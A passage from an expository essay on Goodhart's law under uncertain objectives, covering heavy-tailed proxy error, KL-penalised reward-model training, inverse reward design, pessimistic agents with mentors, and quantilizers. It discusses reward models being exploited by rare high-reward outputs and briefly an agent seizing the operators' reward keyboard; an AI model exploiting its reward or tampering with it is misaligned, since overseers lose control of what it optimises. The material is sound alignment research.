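Calibration gives much less protection in extreme states, because an agent has few chances to discover its errors there. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a decision-maker uses a model's predictions to choose a treatment level from 0 to 1. The model is accurate and calibrated on past data from randomly assigned treatments, and the decision-maker tests it on separate data. Although the model is accurate on average, optimisation leads to a level where it is badly wrong. If t₀ is the level with the best true outcome, the model predicts (1 + t₀)/2 times that outcome at the chosen level, where the true outcome is zero. For example, if t₀ is 0.99, the model predicts 99.5% of the best possible outcome.

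### What averaging can remove

A mixture does reduce the optimiser's curse if its candidates make different mistakes. Suppose an agent compares a million options that are in fact equally good, and each candidate scores them with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 1. An agent with a single candidate will overrate its chosen option by about 4.9 points on average. If it averages n equally likely candidates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

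√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Multiplying this by 4.86 gives the average amount by which the agent overrates the option it chooses.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | Unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Averaging 100 candidates removes nine-tenths of the problem if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.25, it removes about half, and even an unlimited number of candidates would do hardly any better, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the candidates share. Candidates that come from the same data or the same designers are likely to share some errors, as are reward models trained on the same ratings.

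These figures also suggest a limit to Demski's argument. When errors are normally distributed, the problem grows slowly with more search. An agent with one candidate overrates its choice by about 4.9 points after comparing a million options and about 6.1 after comparing a billion. If the options' true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-scoring option out of a million is still about 3.4 standard deviations better than average. Search is useless or harmful only if the errors are more extreme than this or are unfavourably related to true value.

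### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly very large values become rare. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, with a few people thousands of times richer than most. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

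Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value doesn't, an enormous score is almost certainly due to the error. Choosing options with higher scores then mostly means choosing larger errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves several theorems of this kind. Two of them consider an agent that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, and describe what happens as the threshold rises. Both assume that the error is independent of true value and that true value has a finite average.

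- If true value has no upper limit and the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, the expected true value of the accepted options rises without limit.
- If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of true value is lighter by a factor that grows faster than the threshold, the expected true value returns to the average of all the options. (The theorem requires a slightly stronger form of heavy tail: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them must almost certainly account for it.)

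Kwa and colleagues call the second result catastrophic Goodhart. It means that the agent's selection has achieved nothing, which is catastrophic only if the average option is very bad. That may well be the case when an AI can rearrange the world in any way. Joe Carlsmith, summarising the fear in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, points out that a random arrangement of matter and energy would be worth very little to most of us.

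### Staying close to familiar behaviour

AI developers often try to avoid Goodhart's law by keeping a system close to familiar behaviour. When they train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of outputs have changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that this works poorly if the rewards have a heavy tail with a finite average. For any average reward and any limit on the divergence, however small, some model reaches that reward within that limit.

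The proof uses a model that behaves normally almost all the time but rarely produces an output with a huge reward. Suppose the original model's outputs earn more than t points with probability 1/t³. A trained model that earns over 1,000 points in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points or more on average. Its divergence from the original is about 0.15. If it instead earns over a million points in one case in 100,000, it gains just as much, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so they are no more useful to people, provided that true value has a light tail.

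If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the model that earned 1,000 points in 1% of cases would have a divergence of about 5,000, and the penalty would deter it. When rewards have light tails, any limit on the divergence also limits the average reward. Kwa and colleagues also proved that true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

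### When a proxy becomes harmful

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between score and true value among the highest-scoring options. It calls Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if it becomes negative. The table lists the paper's main cases, and the error is independent of true value in all but the last.

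| True value | Error | Result of ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, and the correlation falls very slowly towards zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | True value rises and then stays level, near its maximum if the error is small |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an almost perfect guide |
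| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Higher scores go with lower true value |
| Exponential, with no lower limit | Power law with the thickest tail for the worst options | True value falls without limit |

(A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x.)

If a proxy's error follows a power law, a high correlation with true value is a poor guarantee that strong optimisation is safe. When true value is bounded, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that an agent whose proxy has a correlation of 0.9 should not narrow its choice beyond the top 49% of options. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the agent would need a correlation of 0.99995.

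El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system that chooses content for a user. The designers' measure underestimated how strongly past content shapes what the user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. But the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They present this as an illustration and accept that it isn't strong evidence about real systems.

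A mixture inherits the heaviest tail among its candidates' errors, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out for averages of several measures. Suppose 99 of 100 equally likely candidates have independent normal errors, but the error of the remaining one exceeds x with a probability of 1/x³. That candidate counts for a hundredth of the average, so it must overrate an option by 1,000 points to raise the average by 10. For any given option, the chance of this is one in a billion. An agent that compares a million options probably won't encounter such an error, but one that compares a billion should expect about one. The normal errors alone would lead it to overrate the highest-rated of a billion options by about 0.6 points. In this case, Demski is right that the mixture only postpones the failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest exploring robust statistics, which offers ways to combine measures without inheriting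 the heavy tail.

### When errors depend on true value

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value, yet selection still fails. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is large for options whose true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest scores come almost entirely from these middle options, so stronger selection leads to mediocre options.

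Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, true value and error are both normal. Let a and b be their variances and c the covariance between them. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

If true value varies more than the error does, the formula always gives a positive result, so a higher threshold means better options. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, because true value rises even though its correlation with the score goes to zero. But light tails alone don't make optimisation safe, because the result can be negative when the error varies more than true value. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the formula gives −0.25m, so people lose a quarter of a point for each point the agent gains.

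In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to occur where true value is low. Selection then drives true value to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. This is the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the rewards from two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for unusual token sequences with very high rewards, but no reward they found was high enough to cause the problem. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found that true performance falls when developers optimise a small reward model too hard. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true value are not independent. Future sources of reward could also have heavy tails, which are common in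 the real world.

Designers don't usually know how the error in an objective behaves in states they have never seen. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that designers therefore can't tell in advance at what point optimisation will become harmful, and that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default. The theorems don't establish this, because whether the result is good or bad depends on assumptions that nobody has checked for advanced AI.

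### Does the argument prove too much?

Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He cites Scott Garrabrant's observation that selecting on a proxy works well if the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated. He also argues that an AI that maximised smiles as a proxy for happiness would fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. An AI that maximised happiness would produce more smiles than usual, but perhaps only a 10⁻³⁰ fraction of those possible. Yudkowsky takes this asymmetry as a hint about the missing conditions.

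Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined an extreme version of the claim, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true. They identify several features a model must have to test the arguments for it, and conclude that formally evaluating them might be exceedingly difficult.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the argument proves too much. In a 2022 essay, he imagines his brother becoming a superintelligent dictator. His brother cares about him, but presumably imperfectly. If strong optimisation turned every imperfect value into disaster, Turner ought to expect a worthless future under his brother's rule, but he expects a good one, at least for his own life. He also believes he could become far more intelligent and still care about his brother.

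One reply is that evolution selected people to care about their relatives, whereas an AI would have no such history. Turner answers that this explains where the ability came from but not how it works. If people can care about each other imperfectly but reliably, an AI might too. However, his evidence is introspective, and nobody has seen a person optimise on that scale. Turner later thought the essay's presentation was somewhat confused.

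Carlsmith raises a similar problem without assuming that people would pass the test. People's values also differ. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of perfect experiences that repeat forever or take place in a simulation, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be worthless. If small differences are fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would be as dangerous to each other as an AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith says one could accept this conclusion. Anyone who rejects it needs to explain which differences are harmless, and the same explanation might cover some AI systems.

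A commenter on the Arbital page suggests that two friends have learned similar concepts of what matters and mainly disagree about how important each thing is. An AI's concept of happiness might instead be one that a strange input could satisfy, much as small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. An agent that gave friendship slightly too little weight would still produce some friendship, as long as it faced diminishing returns. An agent with a faulty concept of friendship might produce none. If this is right, a mixture of candidate objectives that differ only in their weights could be much safer than a mixture whose candidates share a faulty concept.

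Turner also questions the procedure of scoring an enormous number of plans and taking the best. He agrees that it would probably lead to a bad choice, but says that he would know this and so would choose another way. Demski reaches a related conclusion from work on quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions. The more certain such an agent is of its objective, the harder it can safely optimise. He suspects that an agent uncertain about its objective is justified in optimising only to a limited degree, however accurately it represents that uncertainty.

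## The case for adding a more cautious decision rule

Averaging hides how much the candidate objectives disagree. Suppose one option scores 5 under every candidate, while another scores 105 under half of them and −95 under the other half. If the candidates are equally likely, both options average 5, and an agent that maximises the average has no reason to prefer the first. An agent using a worst-case rule would choose the first, because its lowest score is 5, compared with −95 for the second. Other proposals limit how hard the agent searches for a high score.

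### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) combines an uncertain objective with a worst-case rule. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She never considers lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

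Under inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. It knows which environment she had in mind and assumes her function works well there.

1. The robot works out how it would behave in Alice's environment if it followed her function. It summarises this behaviour as a list of average features, φ, such as the length of the path and the time spent on grass.
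2. It considers many possible true reward functions. Each one is a list of weights w, and w·φ is the true reward that the behaviour would earn if w were correct.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each w is, given what Alice wrote:

   P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) × exp(c w·φ) / Z(w)

4. It draws a sample of reward functions from this distribution and takes the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

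The number c represents how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function she could have written, which stops the robot from favouring a w that makes all behaviour look good. Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each of these functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some of the functions, or by treating Alice's function as if she had demonstrated the behaviour c times.

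Alice's environment contained no lava, so any weight on lava fits her choice equally well, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as before. Suppose it can reach the target in four steps by crossing one cell of lava, or in eight steps by going around. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 points. The lava is worth 0 on average, so the short path scores −4 and the detour −8. A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, however unsure it is. The worst case is −14 for the short path and −8 for the detour, so a robot that follows the worst-case rule takes the detour.

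### Choosing a reference point

A worst-case rule compares scores across candidate objectives, so its choice depends on where the zero point of each candidate's scale is set. In the table below, adding 10 points to every score under candidate 2 doesn't change how that candidate ranks the options, but it reverses the agent's choice.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Candidate 2 | 1 | 2 |
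| Lowest score | 1 | **2** |
| Candidate 2 with 10 points added | 11 | 12 |
| Lowest score after the change | **5** | 3 |

An agent that maximises the average prefers A in both versions. To make the worst-case rule consistent, designers can pick one option as a reference and score every option by how much better or worse it is than the reference under each candidate. If B is the reference, A scores 2 under candidate 1 and −1 under candidate 2, so the agent stays with B. If A is the reference, the agent stays with A. The agent leaves the reference only for an option that is better under every candidate, so the choice of reference largely determines what a very uncertain agent does.

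Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references. If the reference is the starting state, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If the reference is average behaviour in the training environment, the robot tries to do something familiar. The third reference reflects how much reward other paths in the same environment could earn. Average training behaviour worked best as a reference, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the best reference to vary from one situation to another.

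They also compared taking the worst case for a whole path with taking it separately at each step. The per-step version is more pessimistic, because a different reward function can be the worst one at every step, but it proved much more robust. They suspect this is because the robot only has a sample of reward functions. Suppose a map contains three unfamiliar terrains, and a tenth of the possible functions penalise each of them, independently of the others. In a sample of 100 functions, at least one will almost certainly penalise any given terrain, but there is only about a 10% chance that the sample includes a function that penalises all three.

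Worst-case planning is one of several ways to use the robot's uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using inverse reward design entered lava with how often a robot that took the written reward literally did.

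In the simplest test, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer had given no thought to the weight on lava. In a second test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other, so a literal robot that relied on the wrong sensor might head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design accounted for the fact that the designer could equally well have relied on either sensor, so it went to a target that both identified. It reliably avoided the lava in both of these simple tests.

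In the harder tests, the robot had no indicator for lava. It saw each cell as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were similar to those of the simple tests. When they instead trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to the labels, every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design also had a harder inference problem, because it had to find a linear function that explained the behaviour and work out where that function was uncertain.

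These experiments support combining uncertainty with worst-case planning, but only in a small world where a linear function of the robot's observations could describe the true reward fairly well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had seen terrain as colour values, probably none of its candidate functions would have come close to the true reward. They also assume a simple model of the designer's mistakes, without systematic biases.

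The robot would also avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method and assumes little about the possible true rewards, except that the agent has a prior over them that it can update at least approximately.

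### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about an idealised agent. The agent considers many models of the world, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. Each model therefore includes a hypothesis about what the reward depends on, which is much like a candidate objective.

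The agent ranks its models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. Suppose five models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12%, 2% and 1%. With β at 95%, the agent keeps the first three, and with β at 98%, it keeps four. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across the models it kept, and chooses the plan for which this is highest.

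An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. Before each action, the agent randomly picks one of its world models and one of its models of the mentor, weighted by their probabilities. It uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. The agent lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

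The theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before E fit this model and the true one equally well, so they never change the ratio between the two models' probabilities. As long as the agent keeps this model in its set, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so the agent will choose something else or hand over to the mentor.

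If the doomsday model has an initial probability of w, the chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

The mentor might still cause E, but if the mentor can be trusted not to, E will probably never happen. The designers don't need to describe E or even be able to recognise it, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes. However, β may have to be extremely high. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%, and at a β of 95% the formula gives no guarantee. A long initial period in which only the mentor acts would help, because it would raise the probability of both the true model and the doomsday model.

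The theorem applies equally to beneficial events, such as the first cure for a disease. An agent that avoided everything unprecedented could hardly act, since every situation is new in some respect. The amount of novelty an agent accepts depends on β and on the prior probability it assigns to each doomsday model.

A cautious agent can still become useful eventually. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1 point, and tails, which earns half a point. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. These results hold in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to get there.

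Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent whose operators type its reward into a computer. Under one of the agent's models, the reward might be whatever number someone enters, and under another it might reflect how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent would notice that seizing it would earn a low reward under the second model. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and don't claim that it settles the question.

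Nobody can build this agent in its general form. The theorem holds only if the agent's models include the true environment and a doomsday copy of it for each relevant event. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. Updating probabilities over such a set is intractable, so the agent is practical only when the set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve some of the protection.

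### Armstrong's objection to the minimum

Someone who always planned for the worst plausible outcome would never get into a car. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. One way to soften the rule is to ignore the lowest few scores. *Quantile Maximization* studies decision-makers who judge an action by a chosen quantile of its possible outcomes, with the worst and best cases as the two extremes. An agent that used the tenth percentile would ignore a 9% chance of disaster, however severe.

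Armstrong has a more basic objection, which he develops with his model of simple goods, necessities and possible disasters. In its corrected form, each candidate objective in the model is

U = S × H − Σ e⁻ᵛ

S is the sum of the simple goods that really matter. H is 1 if every real necessity is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The final sum covers the variables v that really can become disastrous. The candidates differ only in which variables are real. Suppose n of the N variables of a given type are real, and the agent has no idea which. The table compares an agent that maximises the average of the candidates with one that maximises their minimum.

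| Type of variable | Average of the candidates | Minimum of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple good | Every good counts, multiplied by n/N | Only the n lowest goods count |
| Possible necessity | Losing one costs n/N of the value of the simple goods | Losing one costs all the value of the simple goods |
| Possible disaster | Exponential penalty, multiplied by n/N | Full exponential penalty |

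The two rules lead to similar behaviour towards possible disasters, because an exponential penalty soon outweighs a constant factor. They differ greatly over necessities. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion possible necessities, of which only one is real. An agent that maximises the minimum won't risk losing any of them, while an agent that maximises the average gives almost no weight to losing one.

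The minimum does even worse once a possible necessity has been lost. Suppose the simple goods are worth 1,000 points, and one of 100 possible necessities has already fallen to zero. If 10 of the 100 are real, the average value of the simple goods is still 900 points. Their minimum value is zero, because the missing variable is essential under some candidates. An agent that maximises the minimum would therefore give up almost all the simple goods for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring that variable.

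Armstrong concludes from such cases that anyone who prefers a minimum must think the average would lead to some particular problem. They can then decide how bad that problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and include this in the mixture, which can also weigh it against other goals. He admits that he hasn't fully proved this. He also considers a practical argument for the minimum, that people might make more mistakes when they try to express all their preferences in a mixture.

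The shared budget for happiness and beauty gives some support to Armstrong. If the two goods cost the same, the worst-case rule gives about 3.32 units of each, as does a mixture with equal weights. If beauty becomes three times as expensive, the worst-case rule gives 2.32 units of each. A mixture gives the same result only if its weights change to 25% on happiness and 75% on beauty. With equal weights, happiness would stay at 3.32 units and beauty would fall to 1.74.

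A mixture can therefore reproduce the worst-case choice in either situation, but designers would need to know the prices in advance to set the weights. Worst-case rules are still useful when designers can say which objectives are plausible but doubt the probabilities they assign to them. This is close to Demski's worry about mixtures. Armstrong's argument works best when designers can say which outcomes they fear.

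### The geometric average

The geometric average is less extreme than either rule. Instead of adding the candidates' scores, the agent multiplies them, with each one's probability as an exponent:

G(a) = U₁(a)^p₁ × U₂(a)^p₂ × … × Uₙ(a)^pₙ

Demski's agent has a paperclip objective with probability p and a staple objective with probability 1 − p. If each item uses the same amount of metal and the agent uses a fraction s of the metal for paperclips, the geometric average is proportional to sᵖ(1 − s)¹⁻ᵖ. This is highest when s equals p, so the agent divides the metal in proportion to the probabilities. In the table, the worst-case agent ignores unlikely candidate objectives once the others have a total probability above 95%.

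| Probability of the paperclip objective | Paperclip share, average | Paperclip share, geometric average | Paperclip share, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

So, at least in this simple case, giving a candidate weight reserves resources for it under the geometric average but not under the ordinary one. The geometric average also avoids the problem of scale. If every score under one candidate becomes ten times larger, G rises by the same proportion for every option, so the agent's choice stays the same.

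The geometric average still depends on where each candidate objective puts its zero. Suppose the agent has enough metal for 100 items, considers the paperclip objective 60% likely, and lives in a world that already contains 100 staples. If the staple objective counts these too, the agent makes only paperclips. Negative scores cause a more serious problem, because the formula no longer gives a sensible ranking. An option that scores zero under even one candidate has a geometric average of zero, even if that candidate has a probability of only one in a million. If every option scores zero under some candidate, the rule ranks them all equally.

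### Quantilizers

Designers can limit how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour instead of combining the candidates differently. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't penalize causing a crash.

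A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D of ordinary actions, such as the strategies that human traders use. It ranks these actions by their score on the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each is in D. When q is 100%, it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero, it chooses the best-scoring ordinary action.

The protection comes from a limit on how much more often the quantilizer can choose any particular action. If it keeps the top 1%, the actions in that group become 100 times as likely, and all others become impossible. In general, the probability Q(a) of any action is at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. The expected harm is then

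Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of actions causes at most 100 times the expected harm of choosing an ordinary action at random. If one trading strategy in a million causes a crash, the quantilizer uses such a strategy at most once in 10,000 times, while a maximiser always uses one if it scores highest. The bound holds however harm is distributed among the actions, so nobody has to know which ones are harmful.

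Quantilizing lowers the score. Suppose proxy scores among ordinary actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary actions do an average of 0.01 points of harm that the proxy doesn't measure. The last column of the table shows the expected value in the worst case, when all the harm comes from the actions that the quantilizer keeps.

| Fraction kept | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed value |
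|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Going from the top 1% of actions to the top 0.1% raises the proxy score by 0.7 points but can raise expected harm by as much as 9 points. Keeping about the top 3% gives the best guarantee. If ordinary actions did only a tenth as much harm, the best share to keep would be about 0.3%, so an agent with a safer base distribution can safely optimise harder.

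A quantilizer is also bad at tasks that people rarely do well. If ordinary behaviour produces a brilliant solution one time in a million, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of actions raises this to at most one in 10,000. To find the solution half the time, it would have to keep only about the top two actions in a million, and the bound would then allow 500,000 times the ordinary harm. A quantilizer cannot make rare good actions more common without allowing the same increase for rare bad ones.

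### Where the quantilizer's guarantee applies

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines when quantilization gives the best available guarantee. He writes the true value of an action as the proxy score plus an unknown remainder, and assumes that the remainder isn't too negative on average across human demonstrations. The best strategy depends on how wrong the proxy can be.

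| What people know about the proxy | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It may overrate actions without limit but underrates them by at most a fixed amount | Quantilization |
| It may underrate actions without limit but overrates them by at most a fixed amount | Imitation or full optimisation |
| It may be wrong without limit in both directions | Imitation |

The first row includes Taylor's original result, in which the proxy can miss harms but not benefits. A quantilizer then does as well as possible against the worst remainder consistent with the demonstrations, so it also follows a kind of worst-case rule. In the last row, some low-scoring actions might do enormous good that the proxy ignores. This could offset enormous harm from high-scoring actions, so the demonstrations would look acceptable on average even though the top-scoring 1% was disastrous.

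Even in the first row, the guarantee depends on how good ordinary behaviour is, so a limit on optimisation gives little protection when bad options are already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a model of five possible outputs, the most common of which has a probability of 50%. With one proxy, moderate optimisation raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, and further optimisation lowers it to about 0.40. With another, true reward falls from the start, because the proxy favours the output that was already the most common. The same happens when the system draws several outputs and keeps the best, which is close to what a quantilizer does.

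Ordinary behaviour can also include actions that remove the limit, because people sometimes build powerful optimisers. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 involves building an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% may choose such a plan up to one time in 100.

The bound weakens further when the agent acts repeatedly. If it keeps the top 1% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions may become 100¹⁰ times as likely as before. This matters little if each action does separate harm, because the total harm is still at most 100 times the ordinary amount. But ten individually harmless trades might together cause a crash. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions by assuming that the harms are independent, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Without that assumption, designers can apply the limit to entire plans,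 but they then need a base distribution over those plans.

### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the real goal. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the car, more than 3,700 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

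Agents that fully optimised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and did badly on the real goal. Quantilizers did better than these agents every time, but they beat simple imitation only on the robot task. There, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation, while those that kept larger fractions barely improved on it. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation.

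Quantilization worked best on the robot task, although the theory offered a guarantee only for Pinball. Carey notes that real quantilizers have only a sample of ordinary behaviour, and that a trained network only approximates the distribution it should follow. His experiments were small, with five runs per method, and they are stronger evidence that full optimisation was harmful than that quantilization is better than copying people. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

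Developers of language models have since adopted a related idea. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces an output's reward with its rank among the original model's outputs, so that an output better than 90% of them scores 0.9. Training then maximises this score minus λ times the usual KL penalty. Only the top 23% of outputs become more likely when λ is 0.1, the top 5% when it is 0.01, and the top 1% when it is 0.001.

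Ranks can't exceed 1, so a single enormous reward no longer has much influence. The exact solution to this training problem also makes any output at most about 1/λ times as likely, which gives the same kind of harm bound as a quantilizer. By contrast, in the heavy-tailed example that Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers, some outputs become ten trillion times as likely while the average divergence stays tiny. But a trained network only approximates the exact solution, so the bound may not hold in practice.

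### Soft optimisation and imperfect beliefs

Quantilizers are one kind of soft optimiser, a system that favours high scores without always taking the highest. The *AISC team report* set out to study variations on them, based on the intuition that uncertainty about goals justifies softer optimisation. The team concluded that it doesn't if the agent has ideal beliefs, because such an agent already discounts implausibly high scores.

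The team worked through several examples in which the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error. In one, the error is normally distributed, but its standard deviation varies randomly from action to action. As the proxy score rises, the expected true value rises and then falls back towards the average, because a very high score probably comes from an action with a very noisy measurement. An agent that knows this chooses an action with a moderate score.

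In an example the team called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", most errors are close to −1, 0 or 1. The expected true value then rises and falls several times as the proxy score increases, so a moderate score isn't necessarily safer than a slightly higher one. A quantilizer would not solve this, because it only keeps the top fraction of options ranked by proxy score.

The team then simulated an agent with imperfect beliefs. The proxy tracked true value for "safe" actions but was useless for "unsafe" ones, which produced some of the highest scores. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could avoid them. When the agent had only an estimate of the ideal beliefs, with errors of the same kind, Goodhart's law reappeared because of the unsafe actions. Adding a layer of beliefs about the estimate's errors would create another estimate with its own errors, and the team doubted that it would help.

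This was their reason for considering soft optimisers, but they left a direct comparison with expected-utility maximisation for future work. They also pointed out that some soft optimisation happens already. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts the network using small random batches of data. If the adjustments stay the same size, the network keeps moving around the point with the lowest error and never settles there, and with many parameters it rarely gets very close. Developers usually shrink the adjustments during training, but the team conjectured that much the same holds then.

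## When compromise outcomes beat extreme ones

An agent that maximises the average of its candidate objectives sometimes compromises between them and sometimes puts all its resources into one. The outcome depends on how quickly each objective's returns diminish and how large its scores are relative to the others'. The effect is easiest to see in an agent that cannot learn more about which objective is correct, because it has no reason to ask or wait.

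### A robot that goes left for ever

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. One possible objective gives it 1 point for each turn on the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot is 50.1% sure that the left objective is correct, so it goes left and stays there, getting an expected 0.501 points per turn. If it moved back and forth between the two ends without stopping, it would get only 0.25, because it would spend half its time on the middle square.

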